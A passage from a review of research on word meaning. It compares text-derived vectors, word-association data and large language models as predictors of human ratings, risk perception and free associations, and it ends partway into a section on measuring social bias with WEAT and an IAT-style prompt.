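4. Predict the ratings in the fifth part, and compute the share of variance explained, R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the average rating.
5. Repeat with each part in turn as the test, and average the five scores.

Suppose three test words have ratings of 2, 5 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 5 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the average, 5, for every word would give 18, so R² is 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. A probe that does worse than predicting the average has a negative R².

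The probes are linear because a more flexible model could recover a property that the vectors encode only very indirectly, and its success would then be due more to the probe than to the vectors.

Across the norms, the median R² was 0.38 for the text vectors, 0.22 for the behaviour vectors and −0.04 for the brain vectors. The brain figure means little because the brain sets cover only 579 to 7,490 words, and some have nearly as many measurements per word as they have words. The participants were also reading or hearing whole sentences, which makes it hard to tell which part of the signal belongs to which word.

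Behaviour is also at a disadvantage here. Its vocabularies are mostly smaller, so the probe has fewer words to learn from, and its vectors are built from several orders of magnitude less data. Even so, the best behaviour set beat the best text set by 0.15 on dominance (how much control people feel), 0.09 on motor ratings, 0.08 on arousal and on goals and needs, and 0.07 on valence. The best text set won by 0.27 on age of acquisition and on part of speech, and by 0.19 on familiarity. The motor result may be partly circular, because the Lancaster ratings are both one of the behaviour sets and among the norms in the database.

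### Adding associations or adding more text

Developers already have text, so they need to know whether behavioural data adds anything to it. The decisive test compares text plus behaviour with text plus more text. A higher score after joining association vectors to text vectors is not enough evidence, because almost any second set of vectors improves a probe a little. It supplies more numbers to work with, and its errors partly cancel those of the first set.

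Hussain and colleagues joined vectors end to end from the two best text sets (word2vec trained on Google News and fastText trained on a web crawl) and the best behaviour set (compressed PPMI scores from Small World of Words). They used the same words throughout, so every probe for a given norm learned from the same amount of data. The table shows the median difference in R² for the categories where the difference was statistically reliable. A positive figure means that adding associations helped more than adding a second text set.

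| Category | Difference in R² |
|---|---|
| Dominance | +0.08 |
| Arousal | +0.07 |
| Valence | +0.05 |
| Specific emotions | +0.04 |
| Goals and needs | +0.04 |
| Motor | +0.03 |
| Social and moral | +0.03 |
| Age of acquisition, familiarity, frequency | −0.04 each |
| Diversity of contexts | −0.04 |
| Speed and accuracy in recognising written words | −0.06 |

Adding word associations to text vectors helps most in capturing how a word makes people feel, and somewhat less in capturing how it relates to their aims, their bodies and other people. The gains are modest, as text plus associations came out ahead in only 11 of the 27 categories. For an all-purpose description of words, adding a second set of text vectors would work about as well.

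The losses may be partly due to how the vectors are built. The association vector for "water" records what people answer to "water", not how often they answer "water" to other cues, and PPMI by design gives less weight to common responses. The association data still contain this frequency information. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, counted how often each German word came up as a response to any cue. These counts predicted word recognition times better than word frequencies in film subtitles did, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 for every age group except first-graders. Subtitle frequencies predict less well in German than in English or Spanish, so the comparison favours the association counts.

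The gains depend on the choice of control. Word2vec and fastText learn in nearly the same way, so a second set of this kind adds little new information, and a text set made by a very different method might have added more. The test shows that associations add information about emotion that another set of static text vectors does not, but that information may still be present in text.

### Predicting what people fear

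Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) made the same kind of comparison for a more practical question in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They asked roughly 1,500 people how risky or safe they considered 1,004 things, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence, and tried to predict the average answers. The traditional method is to ask people further questions about each risk, such as whether it is fatal, whether they dread it and whether exposure is voluntary. A separate group of 2,360 people answered nine such questions.

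| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| BERT, an early transformer language model | 67.7% |
| Word2vec | 71.8% |
| GloVe | 71.9% |
| Associations | 74.9% |
| Two text sets (average over pairs) | 74.1% |
| One text set plus associations (average over pairs) | 79.0% |
| Nine survey questions | 81.8% |
| Nine survey questions plus associations | 91.0% |

As a control, the study also combined two text sets. Combining text with associations explained about five percentage points more than this, even though the associations contain roughly 100,000 times fewer words than the text. Adding associations to the survey questions explained 9 points more than the questions alone, so the associations contain something relevant to risk that the questions leave out. Adding GloVe to the questions and associations brought no further gain.

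One advantage of the survey over the vectors is that a reader can understand its questions. The dimension that explained most of the variation in the nine answers, mainly dread and fatality, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, which helps explain why people call a thing risky. To explain the vectors' predictions in a comparable way, the team had to correlate the errors of each prediction with norms for emotion, concreteness and frequency. The survey questions missed part of the role of emotion and nearly all of the role of frequency, and the vectors captured much of what the questions missed.

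Vectors can also be applied to things no survey has asked about. Of some 15,000 BBC headlines, 65% contain at least one of the 1,004 risks, but all contain words that have both kinds of vector. As a demonstration, the team estimated how risky each headline would sound by averaging over its words, but had no readers' ratings to compare the estimates with.

All these figures concern how dangerous people think something is. Predictions with a perfect score would reproduce the public's exaggerated fears along with its reasonable ones. An assistant could use such predictions to decide how to explain a vaccine to a nervous parent, but it would need other evidence to judge whether the vaccine is safe.

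### What associations contain that static text vectors lack

In the 2016 comparison by De Deyne and colleagues, associations predicted similarity judgements better than text on average, but their lead varied widely between tests. On one set of relatedness ratings, associations and text were nearly level, at 0.79 and 0.78. On SimLex-999, where people rated how similar two things are and not just how related, associations scored 0.68 and word2vec 0.43. The advantage also depended on asking each person for three answers. With first answers only, the simple association vectors, which leave out indirect paths, dropped from 0.78 to 0.67, the same as simple counts from text.

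To find out why the two kinds of vector differ, De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, added information to both and recorded which improved more. Forty people saw 100 triplets of concrete words, each from a single category, such as falcon, flamingo and penguin, and picked the most related pair in each. Another forty did the same with abstract words, such as bliss, madness and paranoia. The added information was an image-recognition network's description of many photographs of each thing for the concrete words, and nine average ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for the abstract words. The table gives the correlations with people's choices before and after the addition.

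| Triplets | Extra information | Text | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Photographs | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Abstract | Emotional ratings | 0.62 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.82 |

Adding the photographs brought text almost level with associations alone. Adding the emotional ratings closed more than half of text's gap on abstract words but did not improve the associations. The simplest explanation is that associations already contain most of what the emotional ratings could add, and much of what the photographs could. The researchers chose the mix of old and new information that correlated best with these same judgements, which somewhat inflates the gains, but they did this for both text and associations.

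Emotion gets into word associations because people who name the first words that come to mind often evaluate the thing. Aeschbach and colleagues list the ten most frequent responses in six languages, including "tasty", "beautiful" and "pain" in Dutch and "cute" in Mandarin. Someone writing about soup for other readers has less reason to repeat that it is tasty.

Static text vectors do contain a good deal of information about experience, however. In *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023) had Mandarin speakers rate 535 words on 68 features taken from Binder's list, then tried to predict the ratings from text. For an average word, the predicted profile of 68 features correlated at 0.70 with the real one. This overstates how good the predictions are, because some features apply to far more words than others, and guessing the average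 profile works fairly well for any word. One type of probe still reached 0.51 with vectors of random numbers. A more informative measure is how well the predictions ranked the words on a single feature, which averaged 0.49 for the best text vectors and about zero for random ones.

Sensory and motor features were among the more predictable, while features of space, time and number were among the hardest to predict. This fits the finding that captions seldom mention position or number, but it fits poorly with the expectation that touch and smell are the main gap in text.

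### Do answers only predict other answers?

Most of these tests use one set of people's answers to predict another, which may favour associations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also rate familiarity and age of acquisition in surveys, and for those ratings a second text set helped more than associations did.

Nor does behavioural data from one task automatically help with another, as Zemla and Castro (2025), in *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data*, found. They used lists from 63 people who had 30 seconds to name as many birds, fruits or sports as they could. Successive answers in such lists tend to be similar (lion, tiger, cat), with an occasional jump (whale). Zemla and Castro kept the word2vec vectors as they were but gave each of the 300 positions d its own weight w, so that some counted for more than others:

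sim(i, j) = Σ w_d i_d j_d

P(next word is j | last word was i) = exp(sim(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k))

The sum in the second line runs over all the words that anyone listed in the category. If the similarities of "tiger", "elephant" and "whale" to "lion" were 2, 1 and 0, and there were no other animals, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. A program adjusted the weights to make the sequences that people produced as probable as possible.

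With a separate set of weights for each of 27 categories, the best version of the method identified the category of a new person's list 40.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance, so the weights had captured something about how people move through a category. Zemla and Castro then used the weights to predict similarity ratings for eight of the same categories, and the original vectors mostly did better. The weights helped slightly with fruit but made predictions much worse for vegetables, even though listing vegetables and comparing them seem closely related. Earlier work had shown that weights learned from similarity ratings do improve predictions of other similarity ratings. The fluency data were sparse, with some lists as short as five words, and the method assumes that each word is similar to the one before it, which ignores deliberate jumps.

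Brain responses can test models of word meaning without asking people questions about meaning. In *Unraveling lexical semantics in the brain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to record responses to single words. They compared the similarities among these responses with three models: word associations, word2vec, and ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts. Associations matched best, which supports the view that they are closer to how people represent meaning.

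Other brain results do not clearly agree. *Independency of Coding for Affective Similarities and for Word Co-occurrences* reports that word2vec and word associations from Small World of Words gave very similar results around a groove in the left temporal lobe, although the effect of associations extended further back and down. In the psychNorms comparison, the brain data resembled text slightly more than behaviour, but those are the same sparse recordings that failed on nearly everything else. The evidence on emotion is more consistent. The study comparing word2vec with Small World of Words also found that similarity in emotional tone matched activity in the same temporal region independently of word2vec, as expected if static text vectors leave out part of a word's emotional meaning.

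### Newer text models

Nearly all the text vectors in these comparisons come from methods that predate large language models. At first sight, text vectors do poorly in the few results with transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. BERT was the weakest predictor in the risk study. Aeschbach and colleagues tested BGE-M3, a newer transformer that turns text into vectors, on six sets of German relatedness judgements. Its correlation with those judgements averaged 0.52, slightly above fastText's 0.49, while the best association vectors reached 0.73.

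However, Aeschbach and colleagues fed BGE-M3 each word on its own, and Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, show that this is a poor way to extract what a transformer encodes about a word. They probed ten models, including BGE-M3 and chat models of up to 32 billion parameters, for 58 properties from psychNorms. At every layer, they extracted each word's hidden state with the word alone, with the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and as an average over 50 sentences from the web.

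Tikhomirova and Wulff scored each probe by its selectivity, which is its R² minus the R² of an identical probe trained on shuffled ratings. The subtraction removes whatever a probe could achieve with meaningless targets. Context raised median selectivity by 0.11 and helped with all 58 properties. Word frequency was easiest to recover from earlier layers, while valence and concreteness were easiest to recover from later ones. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. A single vector for an isolated word therefore probably understates what a transformer has learned from text, although they tested this on word properties, not on relatedness.

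The German study also comes closest to repeating the psychNorms test. Aeschbach and colleagues predicted ratings of valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness and other properties, mostly for about 1,000 words each. Associations explained 60% of the variance on average, fastText 67% and the two together 72%, and the combination did best for every property. But they did not try combining fastText with a second set of text vectors, so some of the five-point gain may come from having more numbers to predict from. They also left BGE-M3 out of this part of the study.

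Tikhomirova and Wulff had the right models but included no associations. Neither study combines a large model's middle-layer hidden states with associations to check whether the emotional and social norms still benefit. The colour tests give reason for caution, because early models' failure to name the colour of a banana looked like a limit of text until larger models succeeded. So far, the gains of 0.03 to 0.08 are established only for static vectors.

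## Language models tested as if they were participants

Comparisons of static word vectors can't show what large language models leave out. A direct test is to give the models the same questions psychologists give people and compare the answers. Some researchers who have done this conclude that models lack part of human meaning, while others conclude that human-like concepts emerge from text alone. The two groups mostly gave the models different tasks.

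### Ratings on request

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) repeated the Glasgow and Lancaster rating studies with four models, focusing on the 4,442 words that appear in both collections. The models were the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now several generations old. They received nearly the same instructions as the human participants. But when asked how far "you" experience something by touch or smell, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the team asked how far "human beings" experience it instead.

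For each of 18 properties, the team checked whether a model agreed with an individual person at least as closely as another person did.

| Properties | Comparisons (all four models) | Model no worse than a second person | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (valence, concreteness, size and so on) | 28 | 16 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 of 5 |

Similarity to people falls from the first row to the last, and only GPT-4 passed on any sensory or motor property.

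This benchmark is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose each person's rating is the average opinion plus some personal noise, and two people's ratings correlate at R. If a model's ratings correlate at q with the average opinion, and its errors are unrelated to the noise, its correlation with one person is

q × √R

so it does as well as a second person once q reaches √R. If R is 0.36, q need only be 0.6. A model can therefore pass while missing a good deal of what people agree on, which makes the many failures on sensory and motor properties more telling than the passes.

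Raw correlations would mislead in a different way, because they also depend on how consistently people answer. GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for valence and only 0.64 for arousal. Two separate collections of human ratings correlate with each other at 0.93 for valence and only 0.62 for arousal, so human inconsistency explains most of the difference in GPT-4's scores.

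Xu and colleagues also tested whether learning from images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text only. The team measured how visual each property was by correlating people's ratings of it with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and about zero for taste. The more visual a property was, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship explained 70% of the variation in the improvements. It explained 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvements on PaLM. This pattern is what one would expect if images help, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

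Other comparisons show no benefit from image input. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on seven Glasgow properties and the six Lancaster senses. The three models that accept images did no better on the visual ratings than the five that don't. As in the other study, agreement with people was generally better on the Glasgow properties than on the Lancaster senses. Six of the models were small open models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so this evidence is also old.

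The models' ratings could differ widely for the same word. People rate "lemon" at 4.45 out of 5 for taste, while GPT-4o rated it 4.49 and Gemma 2 rated it 0.01. The team kept the original wording of the question, which asks to what extent "you" experience the thing by tasting. A program that has never tasted anything could reasonably answer near zero, so some of the low scores may be due to the question rather than to what the models had learned about lemons.

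Newer models have largely closed the sensory gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, emotion, morality and time. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in early 2026 but have since been superseded. The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. On the five sensory scales, the average correlation was 0.89 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6.

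Self-motion, the only motor scale, remained a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on it, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B had the highest score, 0.69. If the cause were a lack of knowledge, small models should do worst. The larger models' ratings may instead reflect a different meaning of "self-motion" from the one the raters used, for example movement without an outside cause.

### Properties and associations

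Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the 21 models a task that, unlike a rating scale, doesn't specify which property to consider. They took 293 abstract nouns from a German study in which people had named four things that each word brought to mind. For "sympathy", the instructions gave the example "hug, friends, joy, sun", with one word for each kind of answer the researchers distinguished: something one can sense, a social situation, an inner state, and a mere verbal association. Each model answered ten times per word, to match the ten people per word in the original study.

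| | Inner states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models mentioned inner states less than half as often as people did. The correlations measure whether a model gives each kind of answer to the same words as people do. If people responded to "hope" mostly with feelings and to "theory" with hardly any, a model that did the reverse would match people's overall share of feelings but correlate poorly with their answers. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, reached a correlation of only 0.38. The models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled people's.

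The team tried several ways to make the models' answers more like people's. When asked for 12 properties instead of four, the models still listed inner states at about half the human rate or less. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but didn't improve GPT-5.4's. Asking them to recall moments when they had personally encountered the thing made all three leading models worse. Pooling answers from all 21 models, to imitate a group of people, gave a score of 0.39. Two small base models were somewhat closer to people than their post-trained versions were, but they also gave far too many verbal associations.

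The low correlations may partly reflect how the team sorted the answers. The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose labels matched those of two of the researchers about 67% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other only 69% of the time. Replacing the model's labels with the researchers' hardly changed the results, but neither set came from the people who coded the German answers. The ceiling of 0.97 does not account for differences between coding teams, or between German and English words.

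A second experiment suggests that the problem also affects concrete words. People had written clues to help a partner guess a word, and the models did the same. On abstract words, the best model scored 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues treat concrete words as the easy case, but the models scored only 0.36 to 0.53 on them, against the same ceiling. Either models describe both kinds of word differently from people, or the coding lowers every score. Having the same language model code answers from two groups of people would give a fairer ceiling.

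Free association is simpler to score because the answers are single words. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models, like people, tend to answer rare words with more common ones and abstract words with more concrete ones. The clearest difference is that the models' answers vary less. The "beach" example, in which Qwen answered "sand" every time, is typical of that model. Over 490 cues, Qwen gave an average of 1.4 different first answers per cue, while a hundred people gave 38.4.

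Variety depends partly on a setting called temperature. A model gives every possible next piece of text w a score z_w, and the program that runs it picks a piece with probability

P(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σᵥ exp(z_v / T)

where T is the temperature. A higher T makes the probabilities more equal. The next table shows what happens when T rises from 1 to 2. The typicality score is the average popularity of a model's answers among people, in standard deviations above the popularity of an average human answer to the same cue.

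| | Different answers, T = 1 | Typicality, T = 1 | Different answers, T = 2 | Typicality, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 | – | – |
| Mistral | 14.5 | 1.50 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama | 6.8 | 1.81 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | 2.56 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At T = 2, Mistral gives nearly as many different answers as people, but many of its answers are ones that few or no people give. No setting the team tried matched people on both measures. The largest of the three models has only 32 billion parameters, so current models may behave differently.

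*The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025), a small study in Slovene, also found that models' answers were more predictable than people's. It gave three models 20 very positive and 20 very negative cue words. For "dangerous", people's answers included "man" and "dog", while the models tended to offer near-synonyms such as "risky" and "hazardous". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers overlapped most with people's, at 23%, but even the overlap between people is usually below 40%.

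The models also gave more negative answers to negative cues than people did. On a scale where 0 is extremely negative and 0.5 is neutral, people's answers to these cues averaged 0.37, while the models' averaged 0.25 to 0.29. Vintar and Javoršek suggest this is because people often respond with an opposite, such as "life" to "death", and the models almost never did. These figures are only suggestive, because the test used 40 cues and three answers per cue from each model.

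### What the hidden states contain

The main evidence for human-like concepts comes from the models' hidden states rather than their answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied base models, mainly Llama 3 70B from 2024, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They showed the model descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the hidden state just before the model produced "moon". With 24 examples in the prompt, the model named the right word 89% of the time. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat".

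Similarities between these hidden states correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings on SimLex-999, compared with 0.46 for fastText's static vectors. De Deyne and colleagues obtained 0.68 on the same test with word associations, although the hidden states were produced with the help of a definition. The hidden states also predicted how people ranked things within a category, such as animals by speed. Across 52 such rankings, the median correlation was 0.82, compared with agreement of about 0.95 between two halves of the human raters.

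The same hidden states did less well on the odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They predicted 52.4% of the choices, a little over halfway from the 33% expected from guessing to the ceiling of 67.7%. The worst errors came when people had based their choices on colour or texture, which they could see in the photographs. The 66-dimensional description that Hebart and colleagues fitted to the human choices predicted 64%, which gives an idea of how much information in the behavioural data is missing from these hidden states.

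Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare the models' weakness on colour with research on people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people. Part of the gap may therefore come from lacking sight rather than from being a machine. They did not give blind people the odd-one-out task, so whether a text-only model makes the same errors as blind people remains untested.

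Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the hidden states of two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For most of the 14 rating scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. When Gemma 3 4B rated words on the five sensory scales, its ratings correlated with people's at −0.09 on average, but one of its features, which responds mainly to food, correlated at 0.58 with a sensory scale.

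Picking the best match from many features makes the result look somewhat better than it is, and several of the features also responded to unrelated words. As a check, the team artificially held a feature linked to inner states at a high level while the model listed properties. This increased the share of answers about inner states by about nine percentage points. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, although the model ordinarily uses it less than it would need to in order to match people's answers.

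### Whether larger models are more human-like

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 people and five models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten properties, including movement, emotion, animacy and causality. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in order of increasing estimated size. Agreement with people rose with estimated size for eight of the ten properties, but not reliably for emotion or animacy. The overall pattern of similarities among the properties also became more human-like, but the differences Hong and colleagues single out are between GPT-3.5 and each of the other four models. These differences are stronger evidence that GPT-3.5 was unusually poor than that size has a steady effect.

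The researchers then tested the ratings against brain activity. One person told eight stories while a scanner recorded their brain's magnetic fields, and 22 others later listened to the recordings in the same scanner. Both the human and the model ratings helped predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. The larger models again overlapped more with people. The largest differences between models and people concerned animacy, emotion and how social a word is, similar to what the models in the property-listing task tended to leave out.

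The 21-model study is more detailed because it includes several sizes of the same model. On the sensory scales, Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion, while Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion and 0.73 with 70 billion. On the scales for inner states and social content, even the smallest models scored 0.58 or more, so there was less room for improvement. In the property-listing task, size made no consistent difference, and Gemma 3 27B came last.

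Training on images is sometimes proposed to fix problems that increasing model size does not, but the evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2025) for evidence that multimodal training makes a model's concepts of objects more human-like, but the closest matched pairs in the 21-model study do not show this for ratings. The text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.70 and the version that accepts images scored 0.52, with a smaller difference in the same direction at 4 billion parameters. The versions may also differ in other training, so neither comparison establishes how much vision helps.

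### Why the results can differ

A person may rate "justice" as strongly related to emotion, yet answer "court, judge, law, scales" when asked what comes to mind. Rating requires knowing about the connection, while listing properties also requires choosing it over many other true things one could say. Models do well at rating and poorly at listing. On 93 words that appear in both the rating and the property-listing data, counting only the categories that both tasks cover, the 21 models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

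Hidden states can contain information that affects neither task, because what a model writes depends on which parts of its hidden state the later layers use. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say that when models generate ordinary text, they do not necessarily draw on the concepts identified in the study. Researchers can therefore find human-like concepts in the hidden states of a model whose free responses are unlike people's, and both findings can be correct.

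Rating studies usually compare a model's ratings with the average of many people's, so they don't show whether the model's answers vary as much as people's do. Free-association studies can show this, because researchers also measure how much the responses vary.

These differences affect how behavioural data could be used. If a model can already rate a property as people do, training it on more ratings of that property is unlikely to improve it much. If the problem is that the model doesn't mention feelings unprompted, associations and property lists seem better suited than ratings, because they record what people mention unprompted. Whether an assistant should imitate this depends on the assistant's purpose, as with internal and external language.

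### Could models supply the norms themselves?

Psychologists already use language models to rate words, and if the models do this nearly as well as people, human ratings may seem unnecessary. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) explains how to collect ratings from a model. The researcher defines the property, gives a scale with examples for both ends, and asks for a number. Each word should go in a separate query, since earlier words can influence later ratings. If the model's probabilities for each rating are available, an average weighted by them is better than the single most likely rating. For instance, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the estimate is 0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3.

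In their example, the model rated how familiar English words are, and its ratings correlated at 0.8 with people's. A model's rating can be closer to the human average than one person's rating is, because a single person's quirks add noise that the model may not share. Model ratings are often good enough for choosing words for an experiment, and they cost far less than paying thousands of raters.

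Even so, Conde and colleagues recommend using models only to extend human data, because a model's ratings can't be checked for accuracy without human ratings. Where none exist, they advise collecting them for several thousand words first. A high overall correlation can also hide systematic errors. In one study they cite, GPT-4 rated opposites as more similar than people do, and did particularly badly on pairs of concrete words. Curiously, models in the Slovene study almost never named an opposite as an association. The two studies used different models and languages, but testing only one of the tasks would give a misleading idea of how models treat opposites.

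As an objection to collecting behavioural data for training, the argument is partly right. It shows that developers would waste money on mass ratings of valence or concreteness. But correcting a model with its own ratings would mostly teach it what it already does, including its errors. The ratings would be least reliable for the properties on which the model differs from people. One uniform source of answers also cannot replace a varied population.

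### Published norms in the training text

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms are freely available online, and developers train models on large amounts of web text, so a model's training data may include the human ratings it is later tested on. Part of its score would then reflect memorisation. Users of model-generated norms therefore risk relying on a model that does well on the published words but worse on new ones. The problem is more basic for anyone asking whether text alone is enough, because a model that has memorised the norms has already learned from behavioural data.

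Leakage could also produce some of the patterns described above. A table that lists "lemon" beside a number is easy to memorise and directly answers a rating question, but it helps much less with listing properties. Larger models also tend to memorise more, so recall might partly explain why sensory ratings improve so steeply with size. However, the Lancaster norms have been public since 2019 and most of the models tested in 2023 still did badly on them, so having the data online does not guarantee a high score.

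Xu, Peng and colleagues checked their four models against other sets of norms and mostly got similar correlations. For example, GPT-4's valence ratings correlated at 0.93 with the Glasgow ratings and 0.88 with another set. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one prompt or group of raters. The other norms were also public, so leakage is still possible.

Conde, Grandury and colleagues describe several better tests:

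- With a fully open model, such as OLMo 2, researchers can search the training data for the norms. The leading commercial models don't allow this.
- Researchers can collect new ratings, or use ratings that appeared after the model's training data ended. The first is safer because outsiders cannot verify the date that a company gives.
- Some methods try to detect from a model's responses whether a particular piece of text was in its training data. They work on closed models too, but can miss text that was there.

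The Mandarin study comes close to the second test. Hong and colleagues collected their own ratings from 20 people and reported them in 2026, after all five models had been released. The models' ratings correlated with people's on nearly every property, and leaked copies of those ratings cannot explain the agreement. The models may still have learned from older norms for similar words, and the study does not show how much higher they would have scored on published ratings.

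To measure how much memory contributes to a model's agreement with published norms, researchers could ask new participants to rate two sets of words matched for frequency and concreteness, one taken from the norms and one absent from every published collection. They would then compare the model's ratings with the new ratings for both sets, and with the published ratings for the first. If the model agreed with people equally well on both sets, memory would have contributed little. If it matched the published ratings of the first set better than equally reliable new ratings of the same words, that would suggest it had learned the published table itself.

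## Social and cultural bias in text and in human responses

A model that learns from people's semantic judgements is likely to learn their stereotypes too, but text contains many of the same stereotypes. The case for adding behavioural data therefore depends partly on whether people's answers are less biased than text or just biased in different ways.

### Measuring bias in word vectors

Most of the methods descend from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998. Participants sort words with two keys as fast as they can. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. In the other, the pairings swap. People are much quicker in the first round, which suggests that they link flowers with pleasantness. The original participants also found it easier to pair pleasant words with European American names than with African American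 names. Psychologists still argue about what this means. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one view, that the associations reflect regularities in people's surroundings rather than deep-seated individual prejudice.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), applied the idea to text-derived spaces. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity where the IAT uses reaction time. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, it computes how much closer w is to A than to B:

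s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the difference between the two sets of targets, measured in standard deviations (SD):

d = ( mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ) / SD of s over all words in X and Y

Here is an example with invented cosines:

| | love | peace | filth | poison | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
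| daisy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| maggot | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so d is 0.30/0.158 = 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain the difference, one divides the target words at random into two equal sets and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words allow only six such divisions, so chance would produce this result one time in six. The actual test used 25 flowers and 25 insects.

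The researchers' 2016 draft reports Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) effect sizes, calculated from GloVe vectors trained on web text, of d = 1.50 for flowers and insects and 1.41 for European American and African American names. The corresponding Implicit Association Test (IAT) figures were 1.35 and 1.17. These effect sizes aren't comparable across the two tests, because the IAT's depend on how much people vary and the WEAT's on how much words vary.

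A high score also doesn't show that an association is a prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" for any such regularity, including the harmless preference for flowers. With a related method, they recovered the actual proportion of women in different jobs. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias, so it measures neither properly.

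### Models that pass direct tests

The WEAT requires a model's vectors, which outsiders often can't obtain for commercial models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a study that appeared in a journal in 2025, therefore turned the IAT into a prompt. The prompt gives a model two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words, half of them stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. The model has to write one of the labels after each word. The score is

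bias = N(a, Xₐ) / N(a) + N(b, X_b) / N(b) − 1

where N(a) is the number of words the model gave to label a, and N(a, Xₐ) is how many of those fit the stereotype of that group. In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" seven school subjects, of which five were arts or humanities, and gave "boy" seven, of which five were sciences or maths. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time.

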